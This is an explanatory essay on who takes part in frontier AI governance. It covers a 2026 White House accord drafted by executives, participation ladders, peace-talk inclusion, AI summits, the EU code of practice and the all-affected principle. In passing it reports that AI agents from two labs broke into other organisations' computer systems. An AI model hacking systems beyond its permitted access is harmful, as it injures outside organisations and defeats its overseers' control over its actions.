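# Including critics, unions and opposition parties in the governance of frontier AI

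## Who makes the rules for frontier AI and who is left out

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system that counts as frontier AI one year may not count the next. These systems write software, answer scientific questions and operate other computer programs. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, partly because the computing equipment costs so much. These companies also do much of the testing of their own models, so a government that wants to regulate them depends heavily on them for information.

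A governance process is any procedure that produces rules or commitments for AI. The result can be a law, a treaty, a declaration, or a voluntary accord between a government and a handful of firms. The European Union's AI Act is a law that bans certain uses of AI and sorts others by risk, and a code of practice for general-purpose models accompanies it. International summits on AI have produced declarations since the first one, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a non-binding pledge that the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign, according to eWeek's *US and UK Decline ‘Inclusive and Sustainable’ Paris AI Summit Declaration*.

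Civil society means voluntary organisations outside the state and business, such as campaign groups, religious bodies and labour unions. Political parties fit the term badly because, although voluntary, they exist to run the state, and even in opposition they usually hold seats in a legislature.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump gave a lunch at the White House for nearly two dozen technology executives. OpenAI and Anthropic had by then disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into other organisations' computer systems. That evening Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a page of text with a page of signatures. ("Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it.)

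Six executives signed the accord alongside the president, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*: Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google and, for OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names others who came to the lunch but did not sign: Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the data-analysis company Palantir. So Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest firms in the industry, have no obligations under the accord.

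The signatories have four layers of obligations. The accord had no timetable. Dates followed on 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies. CNA (2026) reported the dates from a White House statement.

| Layer | What each company should do | Date from the meeting of 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats; keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
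| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Let an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor | "Aim" to have the committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

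The wording of the December statement varies in strength. The companies "agreed" to hire an auditor and "committed" to minimum standards, but a board committee need only "aim" to meet. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and the text sets no penalties for a company that ignores it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also does not establish a common auditor appointed by government or a single method of testing. Each company can choose who examines it. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the firms already did or had promised some of the steps.

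Although the text is weak, two of its provisions are reasons to seek a say in it. The companies agreed to meet regularly and work out further safety standards among themselves, so the signatories will also write much of what comes next. The text, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, also includes the statement that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress does so, it may well start from a draft that the regulated companies wrote.

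### Who wrote the accord

Within a day, the news outlets Semafor and Politico had reconstructed how the pledge was drafted. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to the state dinner for the Chinese president Xi Jinping the week before the lunch. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) gives the rest of the account, drawing on both outlets. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, and the idea came out of their conversation. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch, while Huang gathered support among the guests. Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect, and two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text.

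No union, independent safety group or opposition leader appears in this account. This does not prove that no outsider saw a draft, because the reports rest on unnamed sources who had no reason to list everyone who received a copy. But only about a week passed between the dinner and the signing, which left little time to circulate a draft widely. The politicians and officials whom reporters placed at the lunch were Trump's own people and the Speaker, who is from his party.

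*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes one signatory, Amodei, as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, and he told reporters that the accord was only "a start". But he signed as the head of a company that competes with the other signatories, so he had a commercial interest that an independent safety group would not have had.

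Such groups may still gain a role through the third layer, since some of them evaluate models professionally. The administration had long distrusted them. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that officials suspected the best-qualified evaluators of ideological leanings because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. The accord softened that position, but it offers evaluators a contract with the company they examine. An auditor can find that a control does not work, but the company or the industry still sets the standard for judging it.

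The bodies that Trump set up afterwards have drawn on much the same people. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads the AI task force, which has 120 days to report. Infostart's *Donald Trump megint lépett egy váratlant MI-ügyben* (2026), a Hungarian news report, names only officials as members, among them the vice-president and the secretaries of defence and the treasury, with the investor David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside advisers. At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). Zuckerberg and Huang, who both signed the accord, sit on that council and so will help advise the government on the dangers of their own products. Business Standard's *Trump names Huang, Zuckerberg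 to 13-member science and tech council* lists them, Su and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin among the council's first 13 members, all of whom came from industry.

### The groups outside, by what they want

People outside this circle have little else in common. They differ in their aims, which largely determine what inviting them to take part could achieve.

Labour unions want a share in the decision. A union usually accepts that the employer will run the business and bargains over the terms. With AI, the terms include how a firm introduces a system, whose work it replaces and what those workers get in return. A union can settle for less than it asked and still call the result a success if it had a real part in the bargaining. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the task force's findings on the workforce and the economy will go to the Department of Labor,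 but it mentions no role for unions.

An opposition party wants to make the decisions itself, so it may agree with every line of an accord and still want to replace the people who signed it. A seat beside them is of doubtful value, because the party would share the blame for the outcome while the government would take most of the credit. Democrats in Congress attacked the White House Accord from outside. "Self-regulation?" said Senator Elizabeth Warren in Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). "That's a recipe for disaster." They had some reason to think voters agreed: Eastland cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter guardrails on AI. Being left out of a lunch is also different for a party than for a union, because a party can come to power. Dille (2026) noted in *Tech policy coalition calls for new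 Congress to set AI safety standards* that the Democrats are due to take over the majority in January, following the November 2026 midterm elections.

Safety critics hold that companies are developing frontier AI too dangerously, and they want a slower or stricter course. They care who writes the rules mainly because it affects what the rules say. In principle, strict rules drafted by other people could satisfy them, while a seat on a committee might not. Some critics come from inside the companies. Common Dreams mentions an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, warning that the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Others are outside the companies and want ordinary legal remedies. Four layers of self-imposed checks do not change the race between developers, and Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told AP that the only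 way to reduce the harms was through liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics".

Hostile movements want to end the project. They are "hostile" in that they reject the aim of a governance process as well as its terms; the word implies nothing about their manners or methods. The White House Accord assumes that companies will keep building more capable systems and addresses how they can do so safely. Someone who thinks companies should not build these systems at all would see no value in any amendment to the four layers.

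It takes some care to tell who belongs in this last group. Residents in many parts of the United States are fighting the construction of data centres, the large computing sites that AI needs, over electricity bills, water and land. Common Dreams reports that Johnson has suggested the protests are "a Chinese psyop". Trump treated them as a negotiation. In remarks reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026), he said the companies would support the towns that host their sites: "They'll help with their schools, they'll help with their teachers." Residents who would accept that offer if it were large enough are disputing terms, much as a union does, while those who would refuse any amount reject the project itself. Both can be on the same picket line and look alike from outside, and a government that treats them all as irreconcilable opponents will miss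 the chance to settle with some of them.

One organisation can also fit two categories. A campaign to halt frontier AI permanently on safety grounds shares its reasons with safety critics but makes the demand of a hostile movement. A union may bargain over AI in offices while calling for a ban on it in another line of work. Warren objects to self-regulation, as many safety critics would, and is also a leading member of a party that wants to govern. In such cases the demand is a better guide than the organisation's name, because the demand is what a negotiator has to meet or refuse.

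Some businesses that use AI complain of exclusion, as do opponents of the technology. On 19 November 2026, seven large companies that use AI but do not build frontier models launched America's AI Deployer Council: FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines. In an open letter reported in *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI* (Mills 2026), they wrote that corporate America had "so far been left out of the conversation" on AI policy. Their adviser John Bailey told Mills that AI companies have to report incidents to regulators but need not tell the businesses that run the models and have to deal with the consequences. He also worried about what would happen if, after an incident, a developer or the government abruptly shut down a model that other companies had built into critical systems.

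Like a union, the council wants a share in the decision, but its demand comes from firms with far more money and easier access to politicians. If these firms also feel shut out, hostility to AI cannot be the only reason so few groups are included. Including more groups would not necessarily make the rules stricter. A safety critic may want regulators to be able to switch off a dangerous model at once, while an airline that depends on the model wants warning first. Both are now excluded, and including both would bring their disagreement into the rule-making process.

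Two questions remain about the unions, parties, critics and movements that had no known part in the accord. Do they have a claim to take part in making rules that affect them, even if their involvement would not improve the rules? And does leaving them out make agreements fail, because people excluded from an agreement can later block, repeal or wreck it?

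## Degrees of inclusion, from a seat in the room to a veto

Taking part in governance can mean different things. Mark Zuckerberg drafted the White House Accord, while Satya Nadella only attended the lunch. Nadella could keep Microsoft out of the accord, but he could not stop six other companies from signing it. A union that asks for inclusion might want a seat like Nadella's or a drafting role like Zuckerberg's, and an official can grant the seat without granting the drafting role.

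People use "inclusion" to mean four different things. Presence means that a group has someone in the room while others discuss the rules. Voice means that it can put its views to the people who will decide, which is all that consultation provides. Influence means that the group's actions change the rules. Consent means that the decision needs the group's agreement. Invitation lists and agendas show who was present and who spoke, but influence is harder to establish because the text that would have emerged without the group isn't available for comparison.

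Consent also has a weaker and a stronger form. Nadella had the weaker one, since he could refuse only on behalf of his own company. A group with the stronger form can block the rules for everyone. Political scientists call such a group a veto player, meaning an actor whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo.

A group need not acquire these powers in order. It can influence a text without a seat in the room, for example by sending the drafter a good clause or threatening a strike. It can also hold a veto without influencing the wording, as voters do in a referendum on a finished treaty. The most useful power depends on the group's aim. A safety critic who wants one strict testing requirement might get more from an hour with the drafter than from a vote on the whole package.

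### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known scale of participation comes from American housing policy. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) drew on federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, especially Model Cities, which paid cities to plan the renewal of run-down districts. Arnstein had advised the housing department on Model Cities and thought much of what officials called participation was an empty ritual. She saw participation as a redistribution of power, and ranked eight forms of it by how much power citizens had over the result.

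On the two lowest rungs of Arnstein's ladder, manipulation and therapy, people are present but have no influence. In manipulation, officials put residents on advisory committees with no function and cite their names as evidence that "grassroots people" support the plan. Arnstein's example of therapy is a father in Pennsylvania whose baby died after a hospital doctor sent them home. He complained to the local anti-poverty board, which invited him to child-care classes instead of investigating the hospital.

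Arnstein called the next three rungs tokenism. Informing is a one-way flow from officials to citizens. In Providence, Rhode Island, for example, a city official wanted to put four of six small playgrounds in the white half of a mixed neighbourhood. He answered objections with a technical speech about land costs, and the residents' representatives endorsed the plan. Consultation lets citizens give their views, but Arnstein called it a sham on its own, because nothing obliges officials to take account of what they hear. Placation puts a few hand-picked citizens on a board where the other members hold the majority and can outvote them.

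On the top three rungs of Arnstein's ladder, citizens have real power. In a partnership they negotiate with officials and share decisions, delegated power gives them the dominant say over a particular programme, and under citizen control they run it. Her fullest example of partnership is Philadelphia. The city had written an application of more than 400 pages and hastily called a meeting to get community leaders to endorse it. The leaders threatened to protest unless they had time to review it, and the city gave them a couple of weeks. They came back with a new section on citizen participation, which the city added word for word. The residents' organisation got five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, part of which paid for its own planners and organisers. The committee could not send a plan to the city council until it had settled any differences with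 the residents. This gave the residents something close to a veto, although under federal law the council had the last word.

Arnstein's rungs describe what officials are obliged to do, which can differ from what they do. Her article includes a case in which consultation alone worked. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. The residents explained that these shops also gave credit and cashed their wage and welfare cheques. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions instead. They had made an honest mistake and were glad to be corrected. Consultation is much less likely to move officials who understand an objection and have reasons to ignore it.

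In the Model Cities programme, only about fifteen of the first 75 cities shared power to any significant degree, and all but one of those did so because angry citizens pressed for it. Arnstein also described an arrangement for groups too embittered to plan jointly with city hall, in which citizens and officials would work in separate, parallel bodies and the citizens could veto a plan if negotiation failed. This could suit a movement that does not want to sit on a committee with AI companies, but a government would have to trust the movement with a veto.

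Arnstein's ladder fits frontier AI imperfectly. She admitted that neither the powerless nor the powerful are a single bloc, and the outsiders in AI range from striking workers to FedEx. The citizens she described also lived in the neighbourhood that the plan would change, so they had a plausible claim to run it. No single union or campaign can make this claim for everyone AI affects, and giving one of them full control would shut out the rest.

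### Forms of inclusion in peace talks

Peace negotiators have had to work out more varied arrangements, because they often need the support of people whom the armed parties refuse to have at the table. *Broadening participation in peace processes* (Paffenholz, 2014) described nine forms of participation for mediators to choose from. They came from a research project that eventually covered 40 negotiations, listed in Inclusive Peace's *Broadening Participation in Political Negotiations*. The table shows what the rules of each form give a group, with a case for each.

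| Form | What the group gets | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Seat at the negotiating table | Presence and voice; consent only if the rules require everyone's agreement | Armed groups, unarmed opposition and civil society all joined the Congolese talks of 2002, without an equal say |
| Observer status | Presence | A bar association, a religious council and a women's group pressed the parties at the Liberian talks of 2003 |
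| Official consultative forum | Voice, through recommendations to the negotiators | A forum in Guatemala ran alongside the talks of 1994 to 1996 |
| Less formal consultation | Voice, at a greater distance | Civil society networks in Kenya put proposals to the mediators in 2008 |
| Commission set up after the agreement | A part in carrying out the text | Kenya publicly advertised the posts on its commissions |
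| Problem-solving workshop | Voice, through people close to the leaders | Participants sometimes draft text that negotiators can take up |
| Public hearings and polls | Voice for individuals | About 25,000 people joined hearings in Colombia between 1998 and 2002 |
| Referendum | Consent for the electorate as a whole | Greek Cypriots rejected a United Nations plan that Turkish Cypriots had accepted |
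| Mass action | Only what protesters can win by pressure | Three months of demonstrations in Nepal in 2006 helped to end the war |

In *Can Inclusive Peace Processes Work?*, Paffenholz (2015) later reduced the list to seven and warned that detailed rules can cancel the benefit of any of them. At the Somali peace conference that began in 2001, women had a quota of seats on all six reconciliation committees, where they could speak and vote. But every committee decision needed the approval of a leadership committee of male clan elders.

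In Kenya the groups had a weaker formal position and got more. Three civil society forums, one only for women, got most of their demands into the agreements. They handed short papers to the mediators and negotiators, made public statements and lobbied foreign governments. The chief mediator, Kofi Annan, also wanted their proposals, because he could use them to show the parties that a position had wide support. Annan needed something from the groups he consulted, which is seldom true of an official who consults because a rule requires it.

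The Guatemalan forum produced an unusually clear number: Paffenholz reports that about 80% of its recommendations entered the peace agreement. This is good evidence of influence, but it does not mean that the forum caused 80% of anything. The negotiators may have intended to adopt some of the recommendations anyway, and a forum that wants a high score can recommend what the parties already favour. (The project also asked whether influence of this kind makes agreements last, and on that question the quality of a group's influence mattered more than the number of groups.)

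Someone also has to choose the participants. Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organisation, warns that parties to a conflict tend to pick "their" civil society representatives. It distinguishes "invited" spaces, which the powerful open on their own terms, from "claimed" spaces, which people create for themselves. Mass action is the clearest example of the latter.

### The summits at Bletchley Park and in New Delhi

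The British government kept the first AI summit small on purpose. Matt Clifford, who helped plan it, expected "around 100 attendees", split roughly between ministers, the heads of AI companies, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The UK government counted about 150 representatives at the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023.

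Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals protested in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress and two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, coordinated the letter (Cantwell-Corn, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). The signatories included Amnesty International and the American union federation AFL-CIO. They called the summit "a closed door event" and said it had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI".

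The signatories acknowledged that civil society was involved in the summit, but called its involvement "selective and limited". The attendance list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has more than 20 names under "Academia and civil society", among them the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, and the Future of Life Institute, which had called earlier that year for a pause in training the most powerful models. But the heading also covers universities and a government research agency, which may be why Partnership on AI's *Meaningful AI Policy Requires Inclusive, Multistakeholder Participation* describes the organisation's chief executive as one of only a small number of civil society voices there.

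One organisation, the AI Now Institute, was on the attendance list and also signed the letter. The invitation did not meet its objection, because the signatories also disputed the agenda, which the government had chosen. They thought that the government had paid too much attention to speculative dangers from frontier systems and too little to harms that people already suffered, such as "being fired from your job by algorithm". Sunak conceded that the extreme risks were nothing to lose sleep over at present, but said that he focused on them because the consequences would be very serious if they came about, as Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* reported.

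The letter and the guests can have had little effect on the summit's main text, the Bletchley Declaration. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* reports that representatives of 28 countries and the European Union signed it on 1 November, the same day as the open discussions with outside experts, so any influence must have come earlier. The UK government did collect views in the weeks before the summit, but it said only that they had "helped shape the conversation", not the declaration, which needed the consent of governments alone.

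By the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, access was much wider. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, describe working groups and expert groups that met beforehand, civil society sessions on the main programme, and admission for the general public. Their own organisations ran a side event for more than 400 people, so they are criticising a process in which they had better access than most. But the hosts alone set the limits on access, and they kept civil society out on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and senior executives attended.

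More than 90 countries signed the New Delhi declaration, including the United States and China. Campaigners from poorer countries had pressed for its themes of sovereignty and wider access to AI resources, but India's government wanted them too, so their inclusion is weak evidence that campaigners changed anything. Hickok and colleagues say that the text falls short on human rights and has no mechanism to track whether governments keep their voluntary commitments. Meeting those demands would have required concessions from governments. Hickok and colleagues call this pattern a "participation paradox", in which organisers invite civil society to more and more panels but still largely keep it out of setting the agenda and making decisions.

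In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) would deliberately build unequal access into the summits by splitting them into two tracks. In one, leading AI countries and the major AI laboratories would discuss the governance of the most advanced systems. In the other, a wider range of countries and voices would discuss AI in the public interest. Velasco and colleagues argue that the most advanced systems need a focused forum, and that a broad agenda would entangle the summits in wider social disputes. They also say that the laboratories must take part because they build the systems. That is a good reason to include companies, but independent evaluators and safety researchers also have relevant expertise, and the proposed criteria for the first track do not mention them.

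In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all member states, and scheduled meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Companies, academics and civil society can contribute to the discussions. Under the resolution, each meeting produces a summary by its two co-chairs, so outsiders have no negotiated text to amend. Governments are later to seek "common understandings" among themselves, taking account of what others have contributed. The Dialogue gives far more people a voice than Bletchley did, but only states' consent is required. Before the Geneva meeting, Hickok and colleagues urged the organisers to learn from internet governance, where civil society has long had a recognised place in forums.

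### The Senate forums and the EU code of practice

In autumn 2023, four US senators, two from each party, held nine AI Insight Forums behind closed doors. The guests at the first included Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, and several civil rights advocates, alongside Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In May 2024 the senators published their conclusions as a roadmap for Congress. According to Partnership on AI, it called for billions of dollars for AI innovation and contained proposals on labour, safety and election misinformation. Within a week, more than a dozen civil society groups responded with a "shadow report" in which they argued that the senators had put industry's interests ahead of the public's.

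What the outside witnesses achieved is unclear. The roadmap did address labour, but the senators published no earlier drafts, so readers cannot tell whether those passages came from Shuler's testimony or from plans the senators already had. The roadmap was also only advice to congressional committees, so changing its text did not in itself change any law.

The drafting of the European Union's code of practice left a clearer record. Companies that provide general-purpose models can follow the code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office opened the process in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. They released drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025, took comments on each, and finished in July 2025. This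 is consultation on Arnstein's ladder, but participants could see after each round whether the text had changed.

Participants in drafting the code did not all have the same access. Model providers had separate workshops with the chairs, while others relied mainly on large online meetings and written comments. In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave big technology companies a privileged position. The Commission had justified the workshops by saying that providers were the main addressees of the code, and it had promised to share minutes with the other participants. The AI Act makes a similar distinction. Under it, the AI Office may invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society "may support the process". The Commission's answer explains why the drafters had to hear from the companies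 that would carry out the measures, but not why campaigners could not have had workshops too. With minutes, the other participants could learn about a discussion only after it was over.

Early drafts of the code included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every provider of the most powerful models had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks for companies to consider, and the final code did not restore it to the compulsory list, although civil rights groups had argued for keeping it there. This fits the complaint about privileged access, but the drafters also had a legal argument available, because the Act ties "systemic risk" to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can discriminate. The published drafts show that campaigners lost on this point, but not that lobbyists were the reason.

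The code was voluntary, which gave providers another advantage. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. They still had to obey the AI Act, but the Commission wanted signatures, so at each draft a provider could credibly threaten not to sign. A campaign group could also walk out, as Reporters Without Borders did, but the Commission did not need its signature. Whenever rules are voluntary, the companies they cover can refuse them, and this gives those companies influence over the wording even if every participant gets the same speaking time.

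Companies can also gain influence by acting early. Velasco and colleagues list the code of practice among the initiatives that built on commitments from earlier summits, where companies had promised to publish their own risk management frameworks. By the time outsiders arrived for the first plenary in September 2024, some of the vocabulary for the discussion was already established.

### Co-optation and participation-washing

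A group may be worse off for accepting a seat. The classic account of this danger is *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick's study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Congress had created the authority in 1933 to build dams, supply electricity and develop a poor region of the American South, and its leaders promised to work through local people and institutions. Selznick saw that this promise also protected the authority from local enemies. He defined co-optation as absorbing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert threats to its stability or existence.

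Selznick distinguished two forms of co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation shares the outward signs of authority and the burden of the work, but keeps the power. Local farmers' associations, for example, helped the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) run its programmes but had little say in its policy. In informal co-optation, the organisation gives real power to people who could otherwise harm it. The TVA handed much of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers. These allies defended the TVA politically and in return gained influence over its policies. Selznick argued that their influence led the TVA to retreat from public ownership of land around the reservoirs and to become hostile to a federal agency that helped poorer farmers.

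People who warn of co-optation today usually mean the formal version, in which an organisation admits critics in a way that weakens their opposition without giving them power over the outcome. Arnstein heard mayors boast in private of hiring militant black leaders to silence them and destroy their standing among black residents. The movement loses that leader's opposition to the mayor and cannot easily use the leader again. Selznick's other, informal version suggests that critics who can threaten an organisation get better treatment. The authority conceded power to such groups, much as Philadelphia did when residents threatened to oppose its grant. A safety group that cannot obstruct a government should therefore be more suspicious of a generous invitation than a large union needs to be.

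The accusation of co-optation is easy to abuse, because a purist can make it against anyone who settles for less than the full demand. Whether a critic has compromised or been co-opted depends on what it received. A union that drops its opposition to a new system in return for a binding limit on dismissals has compromised, even if the deal is a bad one. It has been co-opted if it receives only a place on an advisory council and the employer dismisses people as planned.

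"Participation-washing" is a related charge against the organiser. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) takes the term from Mona Sloane and colleagues, who used it for projects that draw on a community's time and knowledge for machine learning and give little back. It also cites Abeba Birhane and colleagues, who warned that companies can benefit from the results of participation while the talk of empowerment makes their products look legitimate. All of these researchers were writing about the design of AI systems, where a firm might ask patients or benefit claimants what they want from a product. The charge also applies to rule-making if a government cites a consultation as a reason to accept rules that the consultation did not affect. A consultation that disappoints someone is not necessarily participation-washing, because officials can listen carefully and still reject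 a proposal because it is bad.

### Telling influence from display

A real consultation can look the same on the day as one held for show, so the evidence has to come mostly from documents and rules. Dates are the easiest to check. If a group saw the text only when it was ready for signature, its comments cannot have changed it. Successive drafts are more informative, especially when compared with participants' submissions. Philadelphia's application is about as strong as such evidence gets, because residents' wording was added to it.

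A change is better evidence of influence if the drafters had resisted it and if it requires them to give up money or control. Drafters can add a sentence about human rights to a preamble without giving up either, and they may accept a proposal because they already agreed with it. Five committee seats and a monthly budget for the residents' own planners are therefore stronger evidence of influence than borrowed phrases.

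Organisers can also help by publishing each main proposal with their reason for accepting or rejecting it, so that people can see whether one kind of participant always loses. Paffenholz advises mediators to settle beforehand how a forum's recommendations will reach the negotiating table and whether they will be binding. Without such a rule, negotiators can ignore the forum's report even if they praise the forum.

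Participants have less influence if the organiser chooses them, or if a higher committee can reverse their decisions, as the clan elders could in Somalia. Arnstein also found that partnership worked best when residents had the money to pay their leaders and could hire and dismiss their own experts, because otherwise they depended on the city's staff to explain the city's plan. The same dependence would be severe for a union or small campaign that has to judge a technical standard for frontier models.

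Maas and Moreno Inglés add a harder test, which is whether the people affected can refuse a system altogether. Organisers seldom offer this choice, understandably, since a right of refusal for every affected group could stop almost any project. Without that right, a movement hostile to a system has a say in every question except whether the system should go ahead.

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) compares countries partly on the mechanisms their governments use to bring civil society organisations into AI policy. This indicator can help identify countries that have no such channel. A country with a formal channel may still ignore everything that comes through it, so evidence that the channel exists needs to be combined with evidence of whether the input changed policy drafts.

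All these tests can miss influence that leaves no written trace. A union may privately persuade an official to drop a clause before anyone writes it down, and a company may do the same far more often. Participants' own accounts of their influence are also unreliable. A campaign group may exaggerate its success to attract donations, or deny having any to keep up the pressure. Interviews with the people involved can still reveal some of the unrecorded influence, as they did for the White House Accord.

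These tests can soon be applied to the accord, whose minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027. If the companies show unions and independent evaluators a draft in time for changes, then publish the draft and the final version with the comments, anyone can see what the outsiders changed. If they publish only the final standards and a list of the people they met, the list will be evidence of presence and perhaps of voice.

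## Whether those affected have a claim to take part

A company that signed the White House Accord might ask why it owes unions or campaigners any part in writing the standards. One answer is that including them is fair, because most people think they should have a say in what others do to them. Another is that rule-makers who hear from more people are likely to make fewer mistakes. Campaigners often combine these arguments, but each justifies inviting different people and giving them a different amount of power.

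### The argument from fairness

The argument from fairness runs as follows:

1. People should have a say in decisions that affect them.
2. Decisions about frontier AI affect nearly everyone.
3. Therefore nearly everyone should have a say in decisions about frontier AI.

Political theorists call the opening premise the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim of Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". Scholars usually trace the modern version to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who applied it to governments. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, explains its appeal by arguing that people without a say in the decisions that significantly affect their lives are likely to be subject to forces they can hardly control.

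Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw awkward consequences. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should take part in American elections because the results mattered so much to them. The philosopher Robert Goodin accepts such consequences. According to Fung and Gray, he argued in his 2007 article, *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that could possibly affect them. The political theorist Iris Marion Young held that the moral legitimacy of a democratic decision depends on how far the people it affects could take part in making it, according to *Inclusion and Democracy* (2004), a review of her book of the same name.

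Goodin includes everyone "possibly" affected because participants must be chosen before a decision is made, and whom it affects depends on what is decided. If a regulator blocks the release of a model, the effects fall mainly on the developer and its would-be customers, but if it allows the release and the model is dangerous, the effects could reach anyone.

The argument works only if "affect" means the same thing in both premises. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether a person's interests must be actually, probably or only possibly affected, and whether every interest counts or only the most significant. If any possible effect counts, decisions about frontier AI affect nearly everyone, but so do decisions about American interest rates, and few people would give the whole world a say in those. If only probable and serious effects count, the all-affected principle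 is much more plausible, but someone then has to show who bears such effects. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, reports that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, but many of them would hardly notice a change in the rules on testing, so using the technology is not enough. An office worker whose employer plans to replace her with a model has far more at stake, as does everyone alive if the gravest warnings about AI are right.

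Some theorists prefer the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to the people bound by a government's authority. If a government applied it to one law at a time, it would favour developers, because rules for frontier AI mostly bind them. The European Commission gave a similar reason for holding separate workshops with developers. But a rule that permits a company to release a model also determines what risks other people face, and those people need protection even though the rule doesn't bind them.

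*Defining the demos* (2012) argues that theorists who start from affected interests should look at the limits of permissible action instead of looking for the right voters. A new bakery affects the old one across the street, but the old baker gets no vote on whether it opens. If a company exposes strangers to grave danger, a vote may be irrelevant because the company should not be doing it at all. Many safety critics would agree. But people disagree about how much danger is too much, and someone has to settle that before anyone can enforce a limit, so the question of who decides remains.

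### Who gets the few seats

Even if both premises are true, the billions of people affected cannot all attend a meeting. Goodin argues in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that the all-affected principle concerns only who should have a vote. Separate principles must determine what to put to a vote and whether to vote at all. The argument therefore does not entitle any particular union or campaign to a seat.

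It does help with the choice, though. People can have a say without having a vote, and Fung and Gray mention speaking at a council meeting, joining a protest and belonging to a union. They also include a weaker form, in which the law requires decision-makers to review how their decisions affect people's interests. Some theorists would give people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them. Parent–teacher associations do something similar when they admit pupils' parents but not the whole neighbourhood. By that standard, workers in jobs that companies plan to automate have a stronger claim than the general public to help write rules on dismissals.

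Safety critics cannot use the same reasoning, because an AI system that killed everyone would affect them no more than anybody else. They have the same claim in fairness as any other member of the public, so a claim to a special seat has to rest on what they know.

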